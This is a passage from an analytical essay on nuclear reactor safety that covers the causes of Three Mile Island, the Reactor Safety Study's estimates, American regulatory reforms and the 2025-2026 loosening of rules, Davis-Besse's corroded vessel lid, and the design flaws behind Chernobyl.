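Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering made the same two omissions, although their engineers worked independently. Rosztoczy blames precedent. Manufacturers put into each application whatever had satisfied the NRC in the last one, and the NRC discouraged its reviewers from spending time on parts of a design that nobody had reviewed before. Dozens of utilities received safety reports with the same omissions, which then carried over into the simulators and the training. All three companies were working from the same list of questions, so their agreement was not the confirmation it appeared to be.

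Rosztoczy argues that correcting either omission would have prevented the accident. This seems right for the valve but is less certain for the missing analysis, since Michelson at TVA had done such an analysis by early 1978 and it changed nothing. An analysis in a licence application would have had a better chance of preventing the accident than Michelson's did, because the instructors based their simulator exercises on those applications.

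During licensing, the utility and the NRC had also agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment for weeks after a large break. That was reasonable if emergency cooling worked, since cool cladding hardly reacts with steam, but at Three Mile Island the hydrogen burned within ten hours. Evacuation planning was also based on a hypothetical accident. The zone that the NRC required utilities to plan for extended two miles from this plant, but during the crisis NRC officials discussed evacuating people up to 20 miles away.

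Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room and the rest of the plant around the reactor, recognised during design that there might be too many alarms but did not resolve the problem. After an incident in April 1978, one of the plant's operators complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility made no changes.

### Did the Reactor Safety Study predict it?

The Kemeny Commission thought that WASH-1400's findings on small leaks had come close to predicting the accident. American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the commission wrote that, based on the study's figures, "such an accident should have been expected during that period".

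This is hard to reconcile with the study's headline estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If p is a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt, the chance of at least one melt in 500 reactor-years, a generous round number for American experience, is 1 − (1 − p)^500, which gives the following.

| Assumed rate of core melts | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| One in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 2.5% |
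| One in 4,000 (five times higher) | 12% |
| One in 2,000 | 22% |
| One in 200 | 92% |

Nobody "should have expected" an event with a 2.5 per cent chance. The commission seems to have confused a small leak with the destruction of a core by such a leak.

WASH-1400 estimated that the smallest pipe breaks would occur once in 1,000 reactor-years, which gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years. It also estimated that these breaks would cause 20 core melts in a million reactor-years, or about one for every 50 breaks. The commission was roughly right if "such an accident" means a small loss-of-coolant accident, but not if it means what happened to the fuel at Three Mile Island, which WASH-1400 had rated very unlikely.

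The study had also modelled a different kind of plant, Surry, whose reactor came from Westinghouse. According to Rosztoczy, the steam generators in Babcock and Wilcox's plants held a quarter as much water as those in some rival designs, so any loss of feedwater raised the reactor's pressure faster and the relief valve opened more often. The valve also stuck open at more than ten times the rate in other designs. Rosztoczy counts seven such failures before Three Mile Island, while other records list nine.

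Suppose the true number, including Three Mile Island, was ten, and each had the one-in-50 chance of a core melt that the study gave small pipe breaks. The chance of at least one melt would then be about 18 per cent. This estimate is crude, because a stuck valve is easier to isolate than a broken pipe, and the study's one in 50 mostly reflected equipment failing to work and operators missing steps. But it suggests that the study's largest error, for this accident, came from applying one plant's leak rate to plants that leaked far more often. Lewis and colleagues had objected to that kind of extension six months earlier.

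The study's fault trees included valves that a worker forgets to reopen. At Three Mile Island, a single test had left both emergency feedwater valves shut, a familiar type of common-cause failure. The fault trees were much weaker on the error that ruined the core, when a trained crew deliberately turned down equipment that was working properly. Analysts can use records to estimate how often people forget a valve, but it is much harder to estimate how often they will misunderstand a situation that their instructors have also misunderstood.

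The accident was about nine times as likely if the true overall rate was one in 2,000 (22 per cent) as if it was the study's one in 20,000 (2.5 per cent). Someone who had thought the two rates equally plausible should afterwards have put about 90 per cent on the higher one, and someone who had favoured the study's rate by ten to one should have ended up close to undecided. Only someone who had been almost certain of the study's rate could have remained confident in it after the accident, and the Lewis review had left little basis for such certainty.

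A single accident gives only a rough estimate of the rate, though. With one accident in 500 reactor-years, the 95 per cent range runs from about one in 90 to about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the study's estimate is almost exactly at the optimistic end. If Babcock and Wilcox's reactors were much worse than the rest, the accident is also weaker evidence about other companies' reactors. The study's event trees also allowed only two outcomes, a safely cooled core or a melted one, whereas about half the core melted at Three Mile Island.

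### Whose mindset?

The first official explanation, from investigators in the NRC's inspection office, blamed the crew. They described a "mindset" in which the operators would do almost anything to avoid filling the cooling circuit completely, and so ignored signs that the core was getting too hot. This describes what the operators did fairly well, but Devanney argues that they "were not culprits; they were scapegoats", because the mindset came from training that the NRC had approved and had been warned about.

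The Kemeny Commission heard the word "mindset" constantly in its hearings, and applied it to the regulators and the industry. Roger Mattson, who ran one of the NRC's safety divisions, used it five times in ten minutes. He said people had assumed the operator was "a force for good", so leaving operators out of an analysis would make it more cautious. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the cooling on. It did not think this explained much, because the training was poor, the written procedures were confusing and the lessons of Davis-Besse had not reached the plant. The plant's procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the block valve.

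It also found problems beyond the control room. One was a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions without settling them or telling those who needed to know. It also thought the rules had become so long and complicated that companies and the NRC treated compliance as if it were safety. Given all these problems, it concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable".

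The Rogovin report similarly concluded that the main weaknesses were in management rather than hardware, and warned that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation, "it could happen again".

Devanney considers both inquiries too lenient because neither examined who would pay. By his account, Babcock and Wilcox settled the utility's lawsuit for $47 million, a small part of the cost, and electricity customers bore most of the rest. The utility also sued the NRC for $4 billion, claiming it had failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. The utility lost because the court held that the NRC could decide how much to tell the plants, and the NRC had at least listed the event in a monthly digest. Devanney would abolish the NRC and leave safety to insurers and owners with their own money at stake.

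He has a point about incentives, since nobody at Babcock and Wilcox or the NRC stood to lose much by leaving Dunn's memo unanswered. But heavier liability might not have produced an answer, because a company facing ruin over a known defect has strong reasons both to fix it and to discourage its engineers from documenting it. The people who delayed Dunn's rule were worried about flooding the circuit, a concern based on the same misunderstanding the operators had, and were not obviously protecting profits.

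### Was it a "normal accident"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic explanation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they are complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows quickly from another, with little slack and no easy way to stop.

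Much of what happened at Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory. A fault in cleaning equipment, two forgotten valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light were all small problems, but together they produced readings that made no sense to four licensed operators. Decay heat is a very clear case of tight coupling, since nobody can switch it off while they think. Perrow also argued that added safety devices make a system more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail, and the alarms at Three Mile Island are a fair example. He thought tight coupling and complexity made contradictory demands on operators. Tight coupling requires them to carry out drilled responses immediately, as the crew did, but complexity requires them to stop and work out what is really happening. Perrow thought nuclear power was not worth the risk and that the country should give it up.

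The best reply to the theory is that Kelly, Dunn and Michelson had already described the interaction between the relief valve and the level gauge that surprised the crew. The plant was also less tightly coupled than the theory requires. The crew had about 100 minutes before the core began to uncover, and in that time they needed only to shut one valve or leave the pumps alone. A man coming on shift, who had not spent two hours committed to the wrong explanation, shut the valve.

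Perrow's defenders could answer that organisations this large normally fail to pass on some warnings, and that engineers had foreseen this combination of failures only because a similar one had already occurred at Davis-Besse. A plant has far more possible combinations than anyone can prepare for. That is true, but it changes the argument. An accident that nobody could have foreseen would be evidence against the technology itself, and perhaps against the ability of any amount of regulation to make it safe. Because three organisations had this combination on file, the accident is instead evidence that they handled warnings badly, a more mundane problem that may be solvable.

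The Kemeny Commission and Perrow both saw the accident as inevitable, but the Commission's view is more convincing in this case. The Commission meant that such an accident was inevitable as long as the industry trained, regulated and communicated as it did in 1979. This view can be tested against later experience, because if it is right, better handling of small leaks and near misses should make core damage rarer. If Perrow was right, the next serious accident would come from a different combination of small failures, and removing the causes of this one would do little to prevent it.

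## What changed in American regulation after the accident

The Kemeny Commission had blamed poor training, neglected warnings and a habit of equating compliance with safety, and most of the reforms after 1979 addressed those faults. The NRC introduced some reforms, and the utilities introduced others after seeing one company lose a billion-dollar plant in a morning. The commission's most drastic proposal, to abolish the NRC's five-member board, was not adopted (Blandford and May, 2012, *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*).

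### Operators, inspectors and event reports

Before 1979, a plant had a separate set of emergency instructions for each kind of accident. The crew had to work out which kind was happening before they could choose a set, so if they guessed wrong, they would follow the wrong instructions.

The procedures that replaced them start from symptoms. Whatever has gone wrong, operators check, in order of urgency, whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water is cooling the core, whether something is carrying the heat away, and whether the containment is sound. They act on the first problem they find and can diagnose the cause later. To judge the cooling, they compare the water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. At Three Mile Island this comparison would have shown within minutes that water in the circuit was boiling, whatever the level in the pressuriser. The check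 is close to the rule Bert Dunn had proposed in February 1978. The NRC also required an instrument that displays the margin to boiling, a direct signal of whether the relief valve is open, and training on simulators that copy the plant's own control room.

The NRC had authorised resident inspectors in 1977, before the accident, and afterwards expanded the scheme to at least two at each site. They work for the NRC but have an office at the plant, read its logs, walk through its buildings and can enter the control room unannounced. The agency reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. A plant has about 20,000 safety components, so two inspectors can check only a sample of what goes on.

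The NRC set up an office in 1979 to study events at operating plants and stop warnings from getting lost. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose analysis of small leaks the agency had failed to pass on. Plants had to report specified kinds of events in a standard form, and the office looked for patterns across the industry.

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which grew out of the Oak Ridge study of events in the 1970s, estimates how close each serious event came to core damage. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use the plant's event trees to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. Rasmussen's team had used much the same method to estimate a one in 300 chance for the Browns Ferry fire. An event counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a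 million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Three Mile Island scores 1 because its core was damaged. The programme lets the NRC follow safety trends without waiting for core damage to occur, but it can't score an accident sequence that is missing from the event trees.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC's commissioners finally said how much risk they would accept. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents for an average person living within a mile of a plant. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so this limit comes to roughly one in two million a year. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes for people living within ten miles. About one American in 500 died of cancer each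 year, so this limit comes to roughly one in 500,000 a year.

The commissioners added a subsidiary goal that a large release of radioactivity should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. In practice the NRC usually used a simpler measure, the estimated rate of core damage, and considered a plant likely to meet the goals if that rate was below one in 10,000 reactor-years. At that limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century.

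The NRC's safety goals have no legal force. They served partly to restrain the agency, since a plant that met them comfortably could escape further upgrades. The agency's backfit rule also restrains it, by requiring new demands on existing plants to bring a "cost-justified substantial increase in protection". Many of the upgrades of the 1970s did not have to pass that test.

In 1983 Robert Bernero, an NRC official, said the nuclear community had "got hung up on the safety-goal application" of risk assessment and neglected uses that had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island. Like the commissioners in January 1979, he was distinguishing between finding a plant's weak points and certifying that its total risk was low enough.

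Two years after setting the goals, the NRC told every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses, and they all chose to use probabilistic risk assessment. This addressed one of the main objections to WASH-1400, which had applied the results from two reactors to 98 others. But *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that the NRC had set no minimum standards for the calculations. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, yet Callaway's owner rated some events 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than Wolf Creek's owner did. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be 13 times more dangerous than Sequoyah, a plant of similar design with the same owner, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two.

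Differences that large between near-identical plants probably come more from the analysts than from the reactors. They make it hard to believe that an estimate of, say, one in 15,000 shows that a plant's true figure is below one in 10,000. Most owners also did not calculate the harm to the public, so Lochbaum objected that they had assessed only half of the risk. The studies remained useful for Bernero's other purpose, because an owner can fix a weak pump without knowing the plant's total risk.

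### The industry inspects itself

The utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and still pay for it. Its first head, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, had served in the nuclear navy under Hyman Rickover, and the navy's safety record was the model. INPO sets standards for running plants, reviews training and circulates lessons from events. It also sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to each plant, where they watch people work for a couple of weeks and then rate the plant. Blandford and May think INPO is effective partly because it deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives, so a problem on the plant floor reaches the people who control the budget.

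INPO has power over utilities because an accident at one company's plant hurts all of them, though it can't fine anyone or revoke a licence. This is why Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their rivals', and a bad rating costs money. Although the ratings are kept confidential from the public, insurers use them to set premiums, and Blandford and May report that the financial community uses them to judge utilities' shares.

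INPO keeps the ratings private so that inspectors can be blunt and plant staff can admit mistakes without worrying about headlines or lawsuits. Incidents and performance figures are public. This seems a reasonable trade-off, and the memos at Babcock and Wilcox show how reluctant people can be to put a problem in writing. But outsiders can't tell whether INPO is tough or too lenient.

INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the utility's top two executives left. Peer pressure worked once the regulator had closed the plant, so INPO looks like a good complement to a strict regulator but a doubtful substitute for one. This matters for current proposals to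 copy the arrangement for AI.

### Better results, and several possible reasons

By most measures American plants improved greatly. In the early 1980s the average plant produced only about 55 per cent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. This share, the capacity factor, later rose to nearly 90 per cent, so the same reactor supplied about 60 per cent more electricity. Sudden shutdowns, which used to happen a few times a year at each plant, fell by 75 per cent. Rasmussen's team had traced most of the core-melt risk in boiling-water reactors to disturbances that force a shutdown, so on its model that fall alone would cut the risk in those reactors by more than half.

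The precursor scores also improved. Apart from Three Mile Island, the two highest scores were for the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb shorted out instruments and the steam generators boiled dry. No event in recent decades has scored close to either.

No American commercial reactor core has melted since 1979, in about 4,500 reactor-years. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. If the accident rate had never changed, a single accident in 5,000 reactor-years would still have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first 500. The record does rule out some pessimistic estimates of the accident rate. At a constant rate of one melt in 500 reactor-years, the chance of none in 4,500 is about one in 8,000. At one in 2,000 it is 11 per cent, and at WASH-1400's one in 20,000 it is 80 per cent. The shutdowns and precursors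 are better evidence of improvement because there are more of them.

Wellock, the NRC's historian, gives a good deal of the credit for this improvement to the growing use of risk assessment. One example is the agency's maintenance rule of the early 1990s, which outraged utilities until they found that concentrating on the equipment that mattered most saved them money. But regulation was not the only influence. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, so operators gained experience with designs that no longer changed, and regulators and engineers had time to catch up with them. The older, smaller plants began to close after 1990, which raised the industry average. Owners also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, regardless of regulation, because an idle reactor earns nothing while its loans still have to be repaid.

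These causes reached nearly every plant at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. However, Blandford and May studied accidents in several countries and found that the industry more often adopted lessons that also made plants run more efficiently, such as better procedures, than lessons that cost money now to prevent an uncertain disaster. Regulation's distinctive role is to secure precautions that don't pay for themselves, so it probably mattered least for shutdowns and capacity factors, the measures that improved most visibly.

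### The hole in the lid

The reformed system faced a test in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In a pressurised-water reactor, control rods pass through nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, which holds cooling water containing boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons. A few plants had found cracks in their nozzles. The NRC feared that a large crack could sever a nozzle, and wanted vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its next refuelling, using its risk assessment to argue that the delay was safe. After some internal argument, the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

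During the shutdown, workers found that acid from a leaking crack had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid. In places the acid had gone through all six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressure. If the liner had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident and would have depended on its emergency cooling.

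When the NRC allowed the delay, it estimated the added probability of core damage at 5 in a million. The precursor programme later calculated 6 in 1,000 for the period when the hole existed. That is 1,200 times higher, but it covers a longer period than the few weeks' delay. If it covers a year, the share for a seven-week delay is about 8 in 10,000, still more than 150 times the original estimate. Averaged over the roughly 100 reactors then running, that one hole added about 6 in 100,000 per reactor to the industry's core-damage rate for the year, more than WASH-1400 had estimated for all causes together.

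The analysts had asked how likely a cracked nozzle was to break off, but the danger came from acid dissolving the lid around it, so better arithmetic would not have closed the gap. Some of the evidence was also false or missing. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the regulator, and the company paid a record fine. A year and a half before anyone found the hole, Lochbaum had complained that risk assessments assumed that plants followed every safety rule, that ageing did no damage and that reactor vessels could not fail. All three assumptions were wrong at Davis-Besse, though he had not predicted the corrosion.

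The Union of Concerned Scientists said the NRC had "no spine" in applying risk assessment and that the industry should have paid for better models, but it did not conclude that the agency should give up the method. The NRC admitted mistakes in handling the case but maintained that, given what it knew at the time, the added risk was acceptable under its guidelines. It continued to use risk assessment for similar decisions. Its defence is fair to the officials, but it omits that they knew so little because they had agreed to postpone an inspection. A low risk estimate is a poor reason to delay an inspection that could replace the estimate with an observation.

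An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency accepted all but two. The task force found that neither the NRC nor the industry had widely known about trouble with similar nozzles abroad, and that in some cases they had wrongly decided it did not apply to American plants. Blandford and May consider the episode a management failure at FirstEnergy, the NRC and INPO. But warnings from other plants had led to the inspection that found the hole, whereas warnings about the stuck valve in the 1970s had prompted less action. In 2003 inspectors at the South Texas plant spotted small boron deposits under a reactor vessel, partly because of the closer visual checks that followed Davis-Besse.

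### Did regulation price nuclear power out?

By 2002, the United States had not started building a new reactor in more than two decades. One explanation is that regulators made a safe technology unaffordable. During the 1970s they demanded stronger supports against earthquakes, fireproof construction and separated cables, often when a plant was half built. They had no good way to tell how much each change would improve safety. Some construction sites hired dozens of people to document quality, and the industry joked about how much paperwork a reactor vessel needed before it could ship.

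On this view, the rules cause deaths as well as costing money. David Okrent, the former member of the safeguards committee, put it this way: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." Blandford and May give 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power and 15 for American coal, mostly because coal requires much more mining and transport and pollutes the air. A 1,000-megawatt plant running at 90 per cent capacity produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. By those figures, generating that electricity from coal would kill nearly 120 people a year, compared with one every three years for nuclear power.

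The accident can't be the main cause of the collapse in reactor orders. Utilities cancelled more than 100 orders in the 1970s and early 1980s, about 40 per cent of them before Three Mile Island. Most of the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its rules, also predate the accident. They date from 1970 to 1978, and their number barely changed for the next 20 years.

The industry had other problems besides the rules. Demand for electricity stopped growing as expected, and interest rates soared, which was ruinous for nuclear plants because most of the money is spent before they sell any power. Manufacturers had scaled up quickly, and builders customised each plant. A 1978 law opened the way to competitive electricity markets, in which investors rather than customers bore the cost of overruns. Boston Edison's chief executive admitted that his company had failed to see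 how different a nuclear plant was from a coal or oil plant.

In a Department of Energy survey, utility executives named regulation as a contributing factor in 38 of 100 cancellations. That figure could be too high, because executives had a motive to blame regulators, or too low, because changing rules caused some of the delays and overruns they listed separately. Regulation was probably a large cause of rising costs and a smaller cause of cancelled orders, many of which were for plants whose power turned out not to be needed. The coal comparison applies only to plants that would have replaced coal. Many of the costly changes addressed questions about emergency cooling and fire that the AEC had left unresolved when it issued the permits. Settling them first would have slowed the boom of the 1960s but spared builders some of the rework of the 1970s.

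### Loosening the rules, 2025 and 2026

The belief that regulation was the main obstacle is now American policy. In May 2025 President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. The goal is to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear energy could power. Another order signed the same day covered reactors for military sites, data centres and AI programmes, according to E&E News' *Trump orders dramatic speedup of US nuclear development*.

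Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) counted 33 rules in progress in May 2026, at an agency that normally handles three to six a year. Much of this concerns new designs, including a licensing framework finished 21 months before Congress's deadline. But several changes in 2026 affect plants already running, or the checks described above:

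- In March the commissioners cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, counting savings made in 2025 and others proposed for security. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the residents lose five inspection procedures, whose most important parts move into others, and keep eight.
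- In April the agency disclosed that it would phase out its own programme of mock terrorist attacks on plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).
- In July it proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, and to use fixed thresholds instead.
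- In September it proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight that gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, describes as covering existing plants as well as new applicants.
- In November it narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant matters such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

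Supporters see the changes as an overdue correction. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the orders would "turn the clock back on over 50 years of over regulation", in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Nuclear Push to Power AI Data Centers*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former resident inspector, denies that the agency is rushing, and told reporters that much of the technical groundwork was more than ten years old. To justify the inspection cuts, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation under the current system and several areas where inspectors spent many hours and found very little. This is a serious argument, because inspectors could use the time they spend on programmes that never fail to look for problems such as a corroding reactor lid. But those 25 years began in 2000, so they include the corrosion at Davis-Besse,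 and inspectors may have found little partly because plants expected to be inspected.

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing regulators to abandon established radiation standards without tested replacements, and that the NRC is losing its independence. In the CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen warned that fewer inspections would allow more self-policing. The Department of Energy can authorise experimental reactors itself, and in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses it of secretly cutting hundreds of pages of requirements for them. Under a later NRC rule, companies can draw on these authorisations when they apply for a commercial licence. Rosztoczy's account of Three Mile Island gives reason for concern about relying on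 earlier approvals, because the failure to analyse small leaks had carried over from one approved application to the next.

The agency also has more work and fewer people to do it. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's auditors, found a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the losses included many senior executives and experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank that wants a faster NRC, also sees a risk and urged the government not to damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

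In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the effort to loosen nuclear rules "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory" that overregulation held nuclear power back. The article reports that safety advocates blame cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, among other things. Data centres are raising demand for electricity just as the rules loosen, so a wave of construction would not show which explanation is right.

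The effect on safety will be even harder to measure. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed. Core damage is too rare to serve as the test, since decades could pass without an accident even at twice the agency's benchmark rate of one damaged core a century. The NRC would have to rely on precursors and inspection findings, but it has just cut inspection hours.

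## Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011

Before Three Mile Island, people in three organisations had described the failure, but nobody in the control room knew about it. One accident can't show whether this problem was specific to the United States. The later accidents in the Soviet Union and Japan are a reasonable test, because they were worse and happened in countries with different reactors, regulators and politics.

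### A reactor that gained power as it lost water

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones. In an American plant, the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction fades if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so power rises and produces more steam.

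Slightly less than 1 per cent of the neutrons in a chain reaction emerge late, some of them by many seconds. Physicists write this fraction as β. As long as the reaction depends on these late neutrons, power changes slowly enough to control. If the reactivity, the reactor's tendency to speed up, rises by more than β, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that losing all the water would raise reactivity by 4 to 5 β in an RBMK with well-used fuel. The RBMK's designers, like the AEC, had studied what would happen if a large coolant pipe broke. They calculated that reactivity would rise by 2 β and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that power would instead rise out of control.

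The control rods had a separate fault. A length of graphite hung below each absorbing rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with about 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite first pushed out the water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the bottom of the core briefly gained power. The absorbing part followed slowly, since a full insertion took 18 seconds.

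An emergency shutdown could briefly add reactivity before reducing it. This did little harm if enough other rods were already partway into the core, because those began absorbing neutrons at once. With the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, a shutdown would add reactivity for the first eight seconds. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods. Investigators later calculated that Chernobyl's fourth reactor had the equivalent of eight shortly before it exploded.

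On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it coasted to a stop. Power had fallen almost to nothing during the preparations. The crew withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, reached 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and went ahead with the test. At 1:23:04 they cut off the turbine's steam, and the pumps it was driving began to slow. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later alarms showed power climbing too fast, and within about ten seconds the reactor was bursting.

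The Chernobyl reactor had no American-style containment. The space around the core could withstand the rupture of about two of the core's roughly 1,700 fuel channels. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) reported 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency crews, excluding any from later cancers, and the evacuation of 135,000 people.

### Leningrad and Ignalina

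The designers knew about the steam effect before they started the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and had accepted it to get more energy from each load of fuel. Measurements there from 1973 showed the effect growing to about 5 β as the fuel aged, and Chernobyl's first two reactors behaved the same way.

On 30 November 1975 an operator at Leningrad disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from memoirs. After a shutdown, xenon builds up in a reactor and absorbs neutrons, which makes restarting it hard for a day or two. The crew had an electricity target to meet and restarted the reactor with almost every control rod withdrawn. Power rose too fast in one region of the core while xenon still suppressed the rest, and a fuel channel burst. Staff later removed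 nearly a hundred fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactive release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel, but a ministry commission recognised in 1976 that the design was at fault and asked for work towards a faster shutdown system. No such system was in place by 1986.

Operators elsewhere did not hear the real cause of the Leningrad accident because two ministries ran the plants. Leningrad belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the deliberately vague name of the nuclear weapons ministry, while Kursk and Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Energy. The weapons ministry kept Ministry of Energy staff out of the investigation and would not let them read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the log because the director had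 forbidden it. Within days of the accident, before the commission existed, the government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl, including the one that later exploded.

Part of the lesson reached the operators as the rule about 15 rods, but without the main reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, who ran the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to spread power evenly through the core. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the IAEA group agreed that the operators did not know that having fewer rods in the core made the steam effect stronger. They also had no dial showing the number of rods. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

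Engineers found the rod fault in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. Others found it at about the same time on Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. On 2 February 1984 the design institute wrote to officials and plant directors, including Viktor Bryukhanov at Chernobyl (the history site Forgotten Chernobyl has a translation). The institute described the effect accurately, but called it "a known phenomenon" on which it had already made decisions, and noted that nobody had seen it when all the rods dropped together. It proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods. This restriction never came into force, and Soviet investigators later pointed out that even it would have allowed the equivalent of three to five rods in the core, well below the existing minimum.

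The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific supervisor, was more worried. It warned that a shutdown could add reactivity after one turbine had stopped, and thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, nobody at Chernobyl replied to the designers' warning. Like Joseph Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse, the letter to Bryukhanov presented a real danger as routine business and gave a busy manager no reason to hurry.

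Samoylov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the Soviet Union's most dangerous nuclear stations because it was practically impossible to add a protective shell to their RBMK reactors.

### From operator error to design

The Soviet leadership heard about both faults within ten weeks of the accident. The CPSU Politburo's notes of its secret session on 3 July, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), are held by the National Security Archive. They record a report by Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who presented the official investigation. Shcherbina said that the steam effect was twice as strong as the design had assumed and that the rods could make matters worse at first, but he still ranked the operators' mistakes as the main cause. Gorbachev answered "You just amaze me" when a deputy minister from the weapons ministry said the reactors were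 usable if staff strictly followed the rules.

In August a Soviet delegation led by Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The delegation admitted some design weaknesses, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the rod fault. The IAEA group accepted the account and blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", compounded by features of the reactor.

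The correction came from inside the Soviet Union, where Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had joined the nuclear regulator, led a new investigation from 1989. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institutes refused to hand over the reactor's data, so his team used evidence from the criminal case. By his account, before the Kurchatov Institute prepared the report for Vienna, it had reviewed 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, the rods combined with the steam effect.

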